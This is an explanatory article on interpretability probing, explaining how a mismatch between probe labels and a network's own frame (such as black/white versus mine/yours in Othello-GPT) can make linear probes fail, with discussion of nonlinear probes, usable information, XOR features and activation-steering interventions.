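# When probe labels and a neural network use different frames for the same property

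## What a probe tests and what its labels assume

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the internal activity of a neural network, while the network stays fixed. The property can be almost anything with a known answer, such as the part of speech of a word, the latitude of a city, or the piece on a square of a game board. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, researchers take this as a sign that the network represents it. The method spread through language research in the second half of the 2010s. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) attributes the method's appeal to the fact that researchers could measure how well a network performed but knew little about what its internal vectors represented.

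A bad score is harder to interpret than a good one. Every example used to train a probe needs a label, and labels express a property in particular coordinates, units or categories. The network may represent the same property in different ones. The probe can then fail even though the network has and uses the information, and the score alone can't distinguish this from a case where the information is missing.

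### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The numbers it produces for a given input are called activations. Researchers often treat these activations as the coordinates of a point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a network with d neurons as having a d-dimensional activation space, in which each input gives one point.

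Many of the networks that researchers probe today are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from other token positions. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of layer take their input from the stream through a linear projection.

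The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and no single coordinate is special. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the transformer would behave the same. Searching for a single coordinate that encodes a property will therefore probably fail. A probe instead reads the whole vector, at a layer and token position the experimenter chooses.

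### How researchers train and score a probe

In Belinkov's notation, the network f turns an input x into an output, and f_l(x) is its activations at layer l. A second dataset pairs inputs with values z of the property, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction of z. The experimenter runs the network over the inputs, stores the activations, adjusts the probe's weights to fit the labels, and then scores the probe on held-out examples, since it could score well on the training examples by memorising them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 3.5 million games, used 512 more to decide when to stop training, and tested on another 1,000.

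Their paper also gives the two standard probe designs. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx). It forms a weighted sum of the activations x for each class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)). The inner part, ReLU(W₂x), is a hidden layer in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This layer lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum with a threshold cannot, such as detecting whether exactly one of two signals is on.

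Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probing dataset, which includes the labels. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw score has no fixed meaning until we know how much simple inputs alone would predict.

### Features as directions

Researchers prefer linear probes partly because of the hypothesis that a network encodes each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction for feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

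Elhage, Hume and colleagues expect linear codes largely because of how networks compute. Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. Picking it out of a nonlinear code would take more steps. The features themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, since only the map from features to activations has to be linear. They add that whether a representation counts as linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", a point central to the frame problem.

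The linear representation hypothesis does not hold everywhere. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks encode all features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they encode some features this way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that place the days of the week around a circle. A counterexample cannot refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the feature is not one of those the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Without that definition, the claim that a network does not represent a feature linearly has no settled meaning.

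### One bakery, two frames

Suppose a bakery stands 400 metres east and 300 metres north of the town hall. A walker standing 200 metres south of the bakery and facing north can describe its location as "200 metres straight ahead". If she turns to face east, the bakery is "200 metres to the left", though its map coordinates have not changed. On another street, "200 metres straight ahead" refers to a different building.

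Now suppose she keeps a notebook and records only directions of this kind, all of them correct. A clerk receives the notebook and a list of map coordinates for the places she meant, and has to learn to predict the coordinates from the entries. He will do badly, because "200 metres straight ahead" goes with one pair of coordinates on Monday and another on Tuesday. His list and her notes use different frames, so his failure doesn't show that she had no idea where the bakery was.

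The clerk's list corresponds to the label frame, the coordinates, units or categories in which the experimenter records the property. The notebook corresponds to the model frame, the coordinates, units or categories in which the network encodes and uses the property. A frame mismatch is a difference between the two that matters to the probe. Many differences don't matter. If the notes were in feet and the list in metres, a single multiplication would convert one into the other, and a linear probe would learn that factor as part of its weights. The walker's directions cause trouble because the conversion changes from entry to entry with her position and heading.

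Every probing study makes a choice of this kind, including those that don't involve geography. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares two probes on the same hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter language model, read at the same site. One was trained on final labels and the other on rates computed over repeated runs of the model. The first scored one type of failure above a near miss with probability 0.76, and the second with probability 0.40. Because the activations were identical, the choice of labels was enough to reverse the order of the two types. Frame mismatch need not be the reason, since the two sets of labels may describe different things.

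### Four readings of a failed probe

Early probing studies often treated a low score as a sign that the network did not encode the property. Belinkov quotes a 2018 study saying that low accuracy suggests the information is not in the hidden state, and a more cautious 2017 study saying that the property is not encoded, or not encoded in a useful way. A low score has at least four competing explanations, which lead to different predictions.

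If the information is absent, more data, a larger probe or new labels should not raise the held-out score above what guessing from simple cues would achieve. If it is absent from the whole network, the output should not depend on the property either. When a network's behaviour closely follows the property, the information is therefore probably somewhere in the network, though it may still be missing from the layer that the probe read.

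If a probe is too weak or badly trained, better training or a hidden layer should improve it without changing the labels. A probe that does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones has probably memorised them, and needs more data or tighter limits. A bigger probe can make this worse, because larger probes need more training data, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes. But extra capacity sometimes helps. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, across several languages.

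A probe may also fail because the experimenter applied it at the wrong layer or token position. In that case, the same probe design with the same labels should work at another layer or position. In Nanda and colleagues' Othello network, a probe for whether a square is empty scored 76.8% on the vector that enters the first layer and 98.9% immediately after that layer's attention heads. The score rose because the incoming vector carries only the current move, and the attention heads bring in the earlier ones.

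If a probe scores poorly because its labels use the wrong frame, rewriting the labels should raise the score even when the activations, layer, examples and probe design stay the same. In a network trained on Othello games, linear probe accuracy at one middle layer rose from 75% to 99% when the labels changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". The old labels should also work on a subset of the data where the relation between the two frames is fixed, such as positions where black is to move.

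These explanations can combine. If a probe is trained on the wrong layer and its labels use the wrong frame, correcting only one of these faults may change little.

### Why a stronger probe does not settle it

If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one failed, the information is present in the network, but the result doesn't explain why the linear probe missed it. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the usual inference that a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes would indicate a nonlinear representation. A frame mismatch produces the same gap. The network may represent the property linearly in its own frame, and the probe's hidden layer may be converting it to the frame used by the labels.

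A probe may compute a property that the network itself never computes. Suppose a walker's notebook describes places relative to her and also records where she stood and which way she faced. A clerk who knows trigonometry can work out the map coordinates of every place she mentions, but this shows only that the notebook contains the information needed to calculate them. The walker may never have used map coordinates. Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the extreme case, in which a powerful enough probe extracts the list of moves and calculates the board from scratch. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the activations preserve the input without loss, an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, and then tests this concern with random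 labels.

Belinkov reports an opposing view from Pimentel and colleagues, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. They are right about that, and a strong probe that fails after careful training is better evidence that the information is absent than a weak probe that fails. But to identify the network's frame, we need to know the form in which it holds the information, and a probe that can convert between forms hides this.

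Current practice still leans towards linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses them partly because a nonlinear probe might solve the task by itself, and partly because nonlinear probes raised accuracy across various models in preliminary trials without changing the conclusions. This result suggests that comparisons between models hold for either kind of probe, but it does not test the labels, since both kinds learned from the same ones.

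### What an intervention adds

Even when a linear probe scores highly, the network may not use the information the probe found. Belinkov attributes this to training the probe separately, on stored activations, without involving the network's own task. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream picked the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

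An intervention directly tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The experimenter edits the activations partway through a computation, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction p to the residual stream x, giving x′ = x + αp, where α sets the strength. If p is the direction an Othello network uses to represent a certain square as empty, the edited network should output the moves that would be legal with that square cleared.

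Such a result is stronger evidence than a probe's score because the probe supplies at most the direction of the edit. The later layers, which were not trained on the experimenter's labels, produce the change in output, and they will respond as predicted only if the edit reaches something they use. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) observes that separating two classes is a different task from moving an example from one class to the other. A probe with high accuracy has found a direction that separates the classes in the data. An intervention needs the direction along which a shift makes the network respond as if the value had changed, and the two directions may differ. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues that removed linguistic properties from a language model's activations. Properties that probes could predict well did not always matter much to the model's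 performance.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Nanda is wary of elaborate edits, such as those that use gradient descent to find new activations, because a powerful method can push a network far from its normal operation. When an intervention fails, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) allows only the verdict "not established", meaning that this edit, at this site and strength, produced no evidence of an effect. The network may still use the same information in another subspace or in a nonlinear code.

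## How a change of frame hides a property from a linear probe

As in the bakery example, a linear probe can work despite a change of frame if the same conversion applies to every entry in the data.

### Conversions that a linear probe absorbs

Suppose the activations x encode a property u in the model frame, so that u = Wx + c for some matrix W and constant c. The labels z are in another frame, related to the first by an affine transformation z = Au + b, where A and b are the same for every example. Substituting the first equation into the second gives z = AWx + (Ac + b), which is again a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A linear probe can therefore fit z, just as it can fit u. Changing units, shifting the origin, rotating a map through a fixed angle and renaming categories are all conversions of this kind.

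The result also holds when the encoding is noisy. Least-squares predictions depend linearly on the labels, so a probe refitted to the converted labels gives the old predictions, converted in the same way. If the property is a single number, R² (the share of the label's variance that the probe explains) does not change. If it has several coordinates, the R² of each one can change. For example, if a network encodes east-west position precisely and north-south position roughly, rotating the map by 45 degrees gives two coordinates that the probe predicts moderately well, although the total squared error stays the same.

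### The sign flip

Othello gives a small example of a conversion that a linear probe cannot perform. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on odd moves, when black plays, and −1 on even moves, when white plays. The network stores m and t along separate directions. The experimenter's label y is +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, so y = m × t.

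| Piece | Move | m | t | y = m × t | Label | Guess: black if m + t > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | odd | +1 | +1 | +1 | black | black |
| mine | even | +1 | −1 | −1 | white | white |
| yours | odd | −1 | +1 | −1 | white | white |
| yours | even | −1 | −1 | +1 | black | white (wrong) |

If the four rows are equally common, then E[m], E[t] and E[y] are all zero, where E is the average over the rows. The label's covariance with m is E[ym] = E[m²t] = E[t] = 0, and its covariance with t is E[yt] = E[mt²] = E[m] = 0, because m² and t² are always 1. Least squares computes its weights from these covariances, so both weights are zero. The probe therefore predicts 0 on every row and has an R² of 0, even though m and t together determine the label.

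Logistic regression does no better. It forms a score s = w₁m + w₂t + c and minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)). When all three parameters are zero, the slopes of this loss are −½E[ym], −½E[yt] and −½E[y], which are all zero. Because the loss is convex, these parameters minimise it, so the fitted probe gives every square a 50% chance of being black.

No linear threshold can get all four rows right. Black on the first and last rows requires w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. White on the middle rows likewise requires c < 0. A threshold can get three rows right, as the last column of the table shows, but logistic regression does not produce this solution because it penalises confident mistakes. The score s = m + t − 1 is right by a margin of 1 on three rows and wrong by a margin of 3 on the fourth, for an average loss of 0.997. Setting w₁, w₂ and c to zero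 gives a lower loss of 0.693. The 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured for black and white labels is a different quantity from the three out of four rows here, since their task also includes empty squares.

Unbalanced data can hide the problem. If odd moves make up a share p of the examples, the least-squares weight on m is 2p − 1. At p = 0.75 the weight is 0.5, so the prediction always has the sign of m, and the probe is right 75% of the time. An experimenter could mistake this for a weak or noisy encoding, even though the network stores m perfectly and the score reflects only the mix of moves in the dataset.

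At p = 1 the data contain only odd moves, the label equals m, and the probe is perfect. The same probe is wrong on every even move, where y = −m, but reversing its output makes it perfect on those moves. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports nearly the same result in a trained network. A probe trained on moves of one parity had near-perfect accuracy and transferred reasonably well to the others once its output was flipped. The transfer need not be exact, because the training data cannot determine the probe's weight on t, which is constant within one parity.

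A probe with one hidden layer can solve the pooled problem, because y = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1 on all four rows of the table. The first hidden unit is active only on the top row and the second only on the bottom row, so together they detect black. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes in earlier Othello work did something similar, extracting whose turn it was and whose piece it was, then combining the two.

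### Four kinds of mismatch

The sign flip is a case where the label depends on context. Labels can also fail to match the model's frame in other ways, which produce different patterns of scores.

| Mismatch | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | What would help the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A context variable gates the label | Near chance on balanced pooled data, good within one context | Good if the activations also encode the context | Separate fits for each context, or new labels |
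| The label is a nonlinear function of encoded parts | Anywhere from useless to almost perfect, depending on the range of the data | Good with enough data | Labels for the parts |
| The label sits at the wrong token position | Poor | Poor | Reading another position |
| The label's categories cut across the model's | Good if each model category has its own direction | Good if each label category is a group of whole model categories | Labels in the model's categories |

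A gated label has the form z = A(k)u + b(k), where k is the context. If k is independent of u, a linear probe fitted to all the data learns the average of A(k). This average is zero in the sign flip, where A(k) averages +1 and −1, and for an agent that faces every compass direction equally often, where it averages rotations through every angle. Supplying the context as an extra input does not help, because a weighted sum can add k to u but can't multiply them. The probe in the four-row example already had the context, t, as an input. A context that changes only b(k) causes little trouble, because the probe can add this constant, provided the network encodes it linearly.

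When the label is a nonlinear function of the encoded parts, there may be no context to hold fixed. Suppose a network encodes how far east and north of a station each place lies, and the labels give straight-line distance from the station. If the places are spread evenly in all directions, distance has zero covariance with both coordinates, so a linear probe explains none of its variance. But distance is almost a weighted sum of the coordinates if every place lies one to two kilometres east and one to two kilometres north of the station, and R² is then about 0.99. A good linear score from a narrow range of data is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes the labelled quantity itself.

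If a label is attached to the wrong position, where the vector does not contain the property, neither kind of probe can recover it. In the phrase "love is blind", whether "love" is a noun or a verb depends on the words after it. A model that reads strictly from left to right cannot have that information at the first word, though it may have it at the third. Sam Marks found a milder case in follow-up runs for *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a 2024 forum post. A probe did badly at classifying whether an input had contained "true" or "false", which Marks attributed to reading the last token when the word was in the position before it.

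When the labels and the network use different categories, whether a linear probe works depends on how the network arranges its own categories. Suppose the network sorts animals by species and the labels say "mammal" or "not mammal". If every species has an independent direction, a linear probe can add up the mammals' directions, and it can do the same for any other grouping. If the network packs the species into few dimensions, some groupings will have no linear boundary. A reply to Marks gives the smallest case. Two yes-or-no features give four combinations, and there are 16 ways to label them "yes" or "no", but a straight line can produce at most 14 of these for any four points on a plane. If the network has kept only "lives in water" and "lives on land", whales and sharks share a category, and neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe can separate them because the information is absent.

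### Why mutual information cannot choose a frame

One possible way to choose a frame is to measure the mutual information between a property T and the activations R, which does not require assuming any particular kind of probe. Mutual information is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where the entropy H(T) measures how uncertain the value of T is, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.

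In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. A probe q gives a lower bound on this quantity, H(T) − H_q(T | R), where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average log loss. Pimentel and colleagues prefer complex probes because better probes give tighter bounds.

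The data-processing inequality is I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c, where I(T; R) is the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. Applying c to R can therefore lose information about T but never add any. If c is reversible, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the whole sentence. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is very likely, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence. They concluded that a perfect probe gives insights about language but not about the representation.

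The same argument applies to frames, because given t, we can compute the label as y = mt and recover whose piece it is as m = yt. A network that stores m and t so holds the same information as one that stores y and t. In the balanced four-row example, the activations contain one bit about "black or white" and one bit about "mine or yours", whichever one the network stores, so a perfect estimate of mutual information would be the same for both.

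Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vector in principle identifies the word, so it cannot contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's. But in Finnish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.25 with BERT and 0.19 with fastText, even though they kept the best of 50 probes for each estimate. They attribute such reversals to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. Their estimates therefore partly measured how easily a probe could extract the information. They asked future researchers to define ease of extraction precisely, and named one existing attempt that might qualify.

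### Usable information

That attempt was the work of Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a set V of allowed predictors, each of which turns an input x, or an empty input ∅, into a probability distribution over labels. The set must let a predictor ignore its input, which most models can do by setting some weights to zero. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any allowed predictor achieves:

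H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over guessing without the input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, it equals R² times the total variance of the label. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, a message and its encryption are equally informative to someone who could compute the decryption, but a reader with limited computation can use only the plain text.

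For the sign flip, let V be the set of linear probes with a softmax. The activations (m, t) then contain one usable bit about "mine or yours" and zero about "black or white". If the network stored (y, t) instead, the two values would swap. If V also includes probes with a large enough hidden layer, both values rise to one bit and are equal again. The measure is therefore sensitive to the frame because V is restricted to linear probes.

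Decryption raises usable information (V-information), which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes that wording, arguing that transforming the input creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The two accounts agree on the mathematics, since the inequality was proved for Shannon information, which is a different quantity from V-information.

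The measure can also be computed for single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this pointwise value, unlike the average, can be negative, meaning the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. Negative values can expose a gate. With 75% odd moves in the four-row problem, the best linear probe assigns a probability of 0.75 to the colour suggested by m. Each odd move then scores about +0.58 bits and each even move −1 bit. The average is only 0.19 bits, but the negative values all fall on even moves, a pattern that random noise would not produce.

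R² is better than the linear Gaussian version for comparing labels in different units, because the latter includes the label's variance, which a change from kilometres to metres multiplies by a million. Both frames should also be tested on the same examples, since the gain in R² can depend on the mix of data. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and measured how much their hidden states added to a simple baseline. When the mix of simulated data changed, the linear gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the gain possible from the full input fell almost in proportion.

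The choice of V also needs a justification beyond the mathematics. Linear probes are justified because the next layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection. This makes V-information a good measure of the form in which the network stores a property. It cannot show that the network uses that form, because an MLP layer has its own hidden layer and could compute the product of m and t in one step.

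### When a linear probe can read the product

So far the activations have contained m and t but nothing related to their product. Real networks may also contain something that correlates with it. Marks's post concerns the XOR (exclusive or) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. When the sign flip is written in true and false, "white" is the XOR of "mine" and "odd move", because y = −1 when m and t differ.

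AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that a language model with two linearly readable features might also make their XOR linearly readable, even with no obvious use for it. Marks thought this absurd and set out to refute it. He took statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He trained linear probes on the final token's residual stream at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 2023 language model. One label was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not", a combination with no natural meaning. For this and every other pair of features he tried, a linear probe predicted the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

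The right baseline for this result is 75% rather than chance, because a linear threshold can get three of the four rows of an XOR right. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the individual words but did not beat 75% on the XOR, so the higher accuracy on the trained model came from its training. Some replies report weaker effects. One commenter tested a different model on the sentiment of Amazon reviews and got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. Another found that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only at its last layer and at one stage of training.

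A proposed explanation is that the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on the other. Suppose it writes m along the direction v + εw when t = +1 and along v − εw when t = −1, where ε is small. Then m contributes m(v + εtw) = mv + εmtw to the activations, and the second term contains the product mt. A linear probe can read the label along w if the noise there is low enough and the training method allows large weights. Marks's data fit a faint signal of this kind, since the individual features appeared among the three directions of greatest variation and the XOR only from the sixth onwards.

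Another explanation is that the XOR is a by-product of useful combinations of features. With values of 0 and 1, a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b). A model that stores "the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan" to recognise the basketball player therefore also makes the XOR of those two features readable. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, that a probe combines weak signals from many features, but he was not satisfied with any of the explanations.

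A linear probe can therefore succeed on a gated label. Success with black and white labels would not prove that a network computes with those categories, because the probe's score could come from a weak product term that no later layer uses.

Product terms also complicate testing a probe in a different context from the one it was trained in. On odd moves, m and mt are identical, so if the network stores both equally strongly, a probe for "mine" trained on those moves will give them equal weight. On even moves they have opposite signs, so their contributions cancel and the probe performs at chance. In practice, Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but that probes trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. Shah replied that the basic features probably have much more variance than their XORs, so a probe relies mainly on the basic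 features.

A network can also make only a limited number of such combinations readable. One reply used a theorem by Forster to show that a network needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions to make the XOR of every subset of n features linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions in its residual stream, which is enough for at most 24 features. The bound allows XORs of many pairs, but a model that tracks hundreds of features cannot make all their combinations readable, so some gated labels will stay hidden from any linear probe.

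## Black and white, or mine and yours: the Othello case

The Othello results described so far all come from one small transformer, Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network that learns to continue sequences only memorises statistical regularities or also builds an internal model of the process that produces them. Othello suits this question because a short program can compute the true board after any series of moves, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

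### The game and the network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

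An Othello transcript lists only the squares where players placed discs, not the discs' colours or the flips. A disc that black placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30, so the only way to recover the board is to work through the consequences of every move.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary consists of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data doesn't describe the board, the colours or the rules, so the model has to learn even which squares are neighbours from the move sequences.

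The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was only 0.02%. A version trained on about 140,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

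### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. The best linear probe reached 79.6%, but linear probes on a control, a randomly initialised copy of the network, scored between 71% and 73%, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Training the network therefore added only about seven percentage points.

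Nonlinear probes did far better. Their accuracy on the trained network rose from layer to layer and peaked at 98.3% after the seventh. They never exceeded 75% on the random network, so the probe's hidden layer alone was not enough to calculate the board from whatever move information a random network preserves.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. In their closing section, they described the representation as apparently "nonlinear in an essential way".

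### Edits guided by the nonlinear probe

To find out whether the network used this information, they chose a square, decided what colour it should become, and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported that colour. Each adjustment was a step of gradient descent,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the activation vector, α is the step size and L is the probe's loss when the target is the altered board. Training a probe uses the same kind of calculation to change the probe's weights. Here the weights stayed fixed and the activations changed.

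A single edit in the middle of the network was not enough, because later layers also use information that the edit didn't change. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4, and the next layer restored its original colour. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, always at the most recent move.

They scored each edit by comparing the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there are N such moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Both lists have N entries, so each illegal move in the network's list means a legal one is missing, which adds 2 to the error. For example, if eight moves are legal and seven of them are among the network's top eight, the error is 2.

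Over 1,000 positions that could arise in legal play, the mean error was 0.12 with the edit and 2.68 without it. An error of 0.12 means one wrong move in about 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible boards are the harder test because the network could not have memorised the right moves for them from any game.

### The same network with new labels

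In 2023, Nanda and colleagues used the same trained weights but changed the labels. Their linear probes classified each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black, white or empty. Nanda had first described this encoding in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, where he compared probes for odd and even moves. The table shows the share of squares each type of probe classified correctly, by the number of layers the activations had passed through.

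| Layers passed | Linear probe, absolute labels (%) | Nonlinear probe, absolute labels (%) | Linear probe, relative labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Always choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game would give 61.8%.

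The figures in the last column probably belong one row lower. Nanda and colleagues' probe for empty squares scored only 76.8% on the vector entering the first layer, so a probe cannot score 90.9% there on the harder task of also identifying whose disc is on each square. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) compared the same labels in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and measured 90.8% after the first layer, which fits this shift. Comparing the peaks of the three columns (75.0%, 98.7% and 99.6%) is therefore safer. But even if the last column moves down one row, the linear probe with relative labels beats the nonlinear probe with absolute ones at every layer where both have a score.

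The control on a random network is harder to use here because Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for it, well below what a probe would score by always answering "empty". Li and colleagues' 71% to 73% is the more informative baseline for a linear probe.

After the first attention heads, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly. If 53% of squares are empty, a probe that identified them all and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on about 76% of squares. The linear probe with black and white labels reached 75%, so it had apparently learned where the discs were and almost nothing about their colours, as the sign-flip calculation predicts when odd and even moves are about equally common. Li and colleagues' own linear probes did only a few points better. Garg's 2026 reanalysis, which compares probes with baselines from simple inputs, also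 finds the strongest evidence for a board representation when the labels are relative.

Relative labels suit the task because the rules treat the two colours alike. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the network must predict moves for black and white in turn, whereas a human follows the game by looking at fixed colours. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" can apply one rule on every move, while one that stored colours would need either a second version of the rule or an extra step to convert colours into relative labels.

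The attention heads fit this account. Nanda and colleagues found heads that switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes, so each one always attends either to the moves of the player whose turn it is or to the opponent's. A head that tracked black's moves would attend to the odd moves throughout the game. Hazineh and colleagues classified the heads in their own 8-layer network and found that almost all of those in the third and fourth layers were of these two types.

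### Steering the network by adding a direction

With a linear probe, the edit can be an addition, x′ = x + αp. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square once at every layer, instead of using the repeated gradient steps. They used Li and colleagues' error measure on 1,000 test cases and also tried erasing discs, which the earlier experiments had not included.

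| Edit | Changing a disc's owner | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An error of 0.10 means one wrong move in 20 positions, compared with more than one per position without an edit. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to draw much from. The main finding is that a fixed vector worked as well as a method that recalculates its edit for every position.

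A successful edit by gradient descent is only weak evidence about the frame, because the nonlinear probe's gradient depends on the current activations, which include information about whose turn it is. The direction of the edit can therefore differ between black's turns and white's, even though the target label is always "black". A fixed vector has the same direction on every turn. To work throughout the game, adding it has to produce moves that fit a black disc when black is to play and a white disc when white is to play, so a direction that stood for "black" would push the wrong way on white's turns.

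The edit still changed the predictions only when it covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest this may be because later layers still use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream before the edit, or because the network partly undoes the change.

### Replications and the labels they used

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own networks and probed them using both sets of labels. In their 8-layer network, linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.8% accuracy, while those for mine and yours reached 99.5%. They also trained smaller networks, down to one layer with one attention head. The smallest made legal predictions about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from a larger network after its first layer.

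But the one-layer networks did not seem to use this board. Hazineh and colleagues replaced the activations at a single layer with ones for a different board, then checked whether the outputs moved toward that board's. The edit had no such effect in the one-layer networks, but it worked in a network with four layers and one head. In an 8-layer network it worked best in the middle layers and failed in the last two, although probes there were near their peak accuracy. Li and colleagues had seen something similar when they edited only the deepest layers, and suggested that too little computation remained for the network to adapt its predictions. A relative probe can therefore be almost perfect at a layer where changing the board no longer affects the move.

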